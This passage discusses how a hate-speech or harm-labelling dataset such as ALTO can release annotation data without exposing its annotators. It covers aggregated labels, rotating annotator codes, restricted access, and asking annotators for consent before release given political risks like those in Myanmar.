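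Details that help readers assess a dataset can also help someone find its annotators. ALTO, for example, describes its annotators as women working with its partner organisations. That is useful to readers assessing the pool, but it also narrows the search to a handful of people for anyone who knows one of those organisations.

The safest compromise is to separate the data everyone needs from the data only some researchers need. The public file can give the number of harm labels for each post, such as two out of three, without identifying the annotators. For posts with only one label, it shouldn't include an annotator code. The project can publish agreement scores for each pair of annotators without linking them to individuals, and describe the annotators' backgrounds for the pool as a whole. Even a summary can identify someone if it reports that one of the three annotators belongs to a small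 minority, so some details may have to stay private.

The coded individual labels can go to researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. If that is too risky, the project can run other researchers' analyses itself and release only the results. Outside checking is then slower and under the project's control, but this is better than publishing labels that could get an annotator arrested.

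Giving each annotator a new code for every batch offers some protection too, because identifying the person behind one code no longer reveals all of their labels. It also prevents others from tracking an annotator's standards over time. However, a very strict annotator may still be recognisable in every batch.

Annotators should see the exact files and descriptions before release and be able to refuse publication without losing pay. They should also choose whether to appear in the acknowledgements. The project should ask about both before the work starts and again just before release, because the political situation may have changed, as it did in Myanmar, and the project can't withdraw labels once others have downloaded them.
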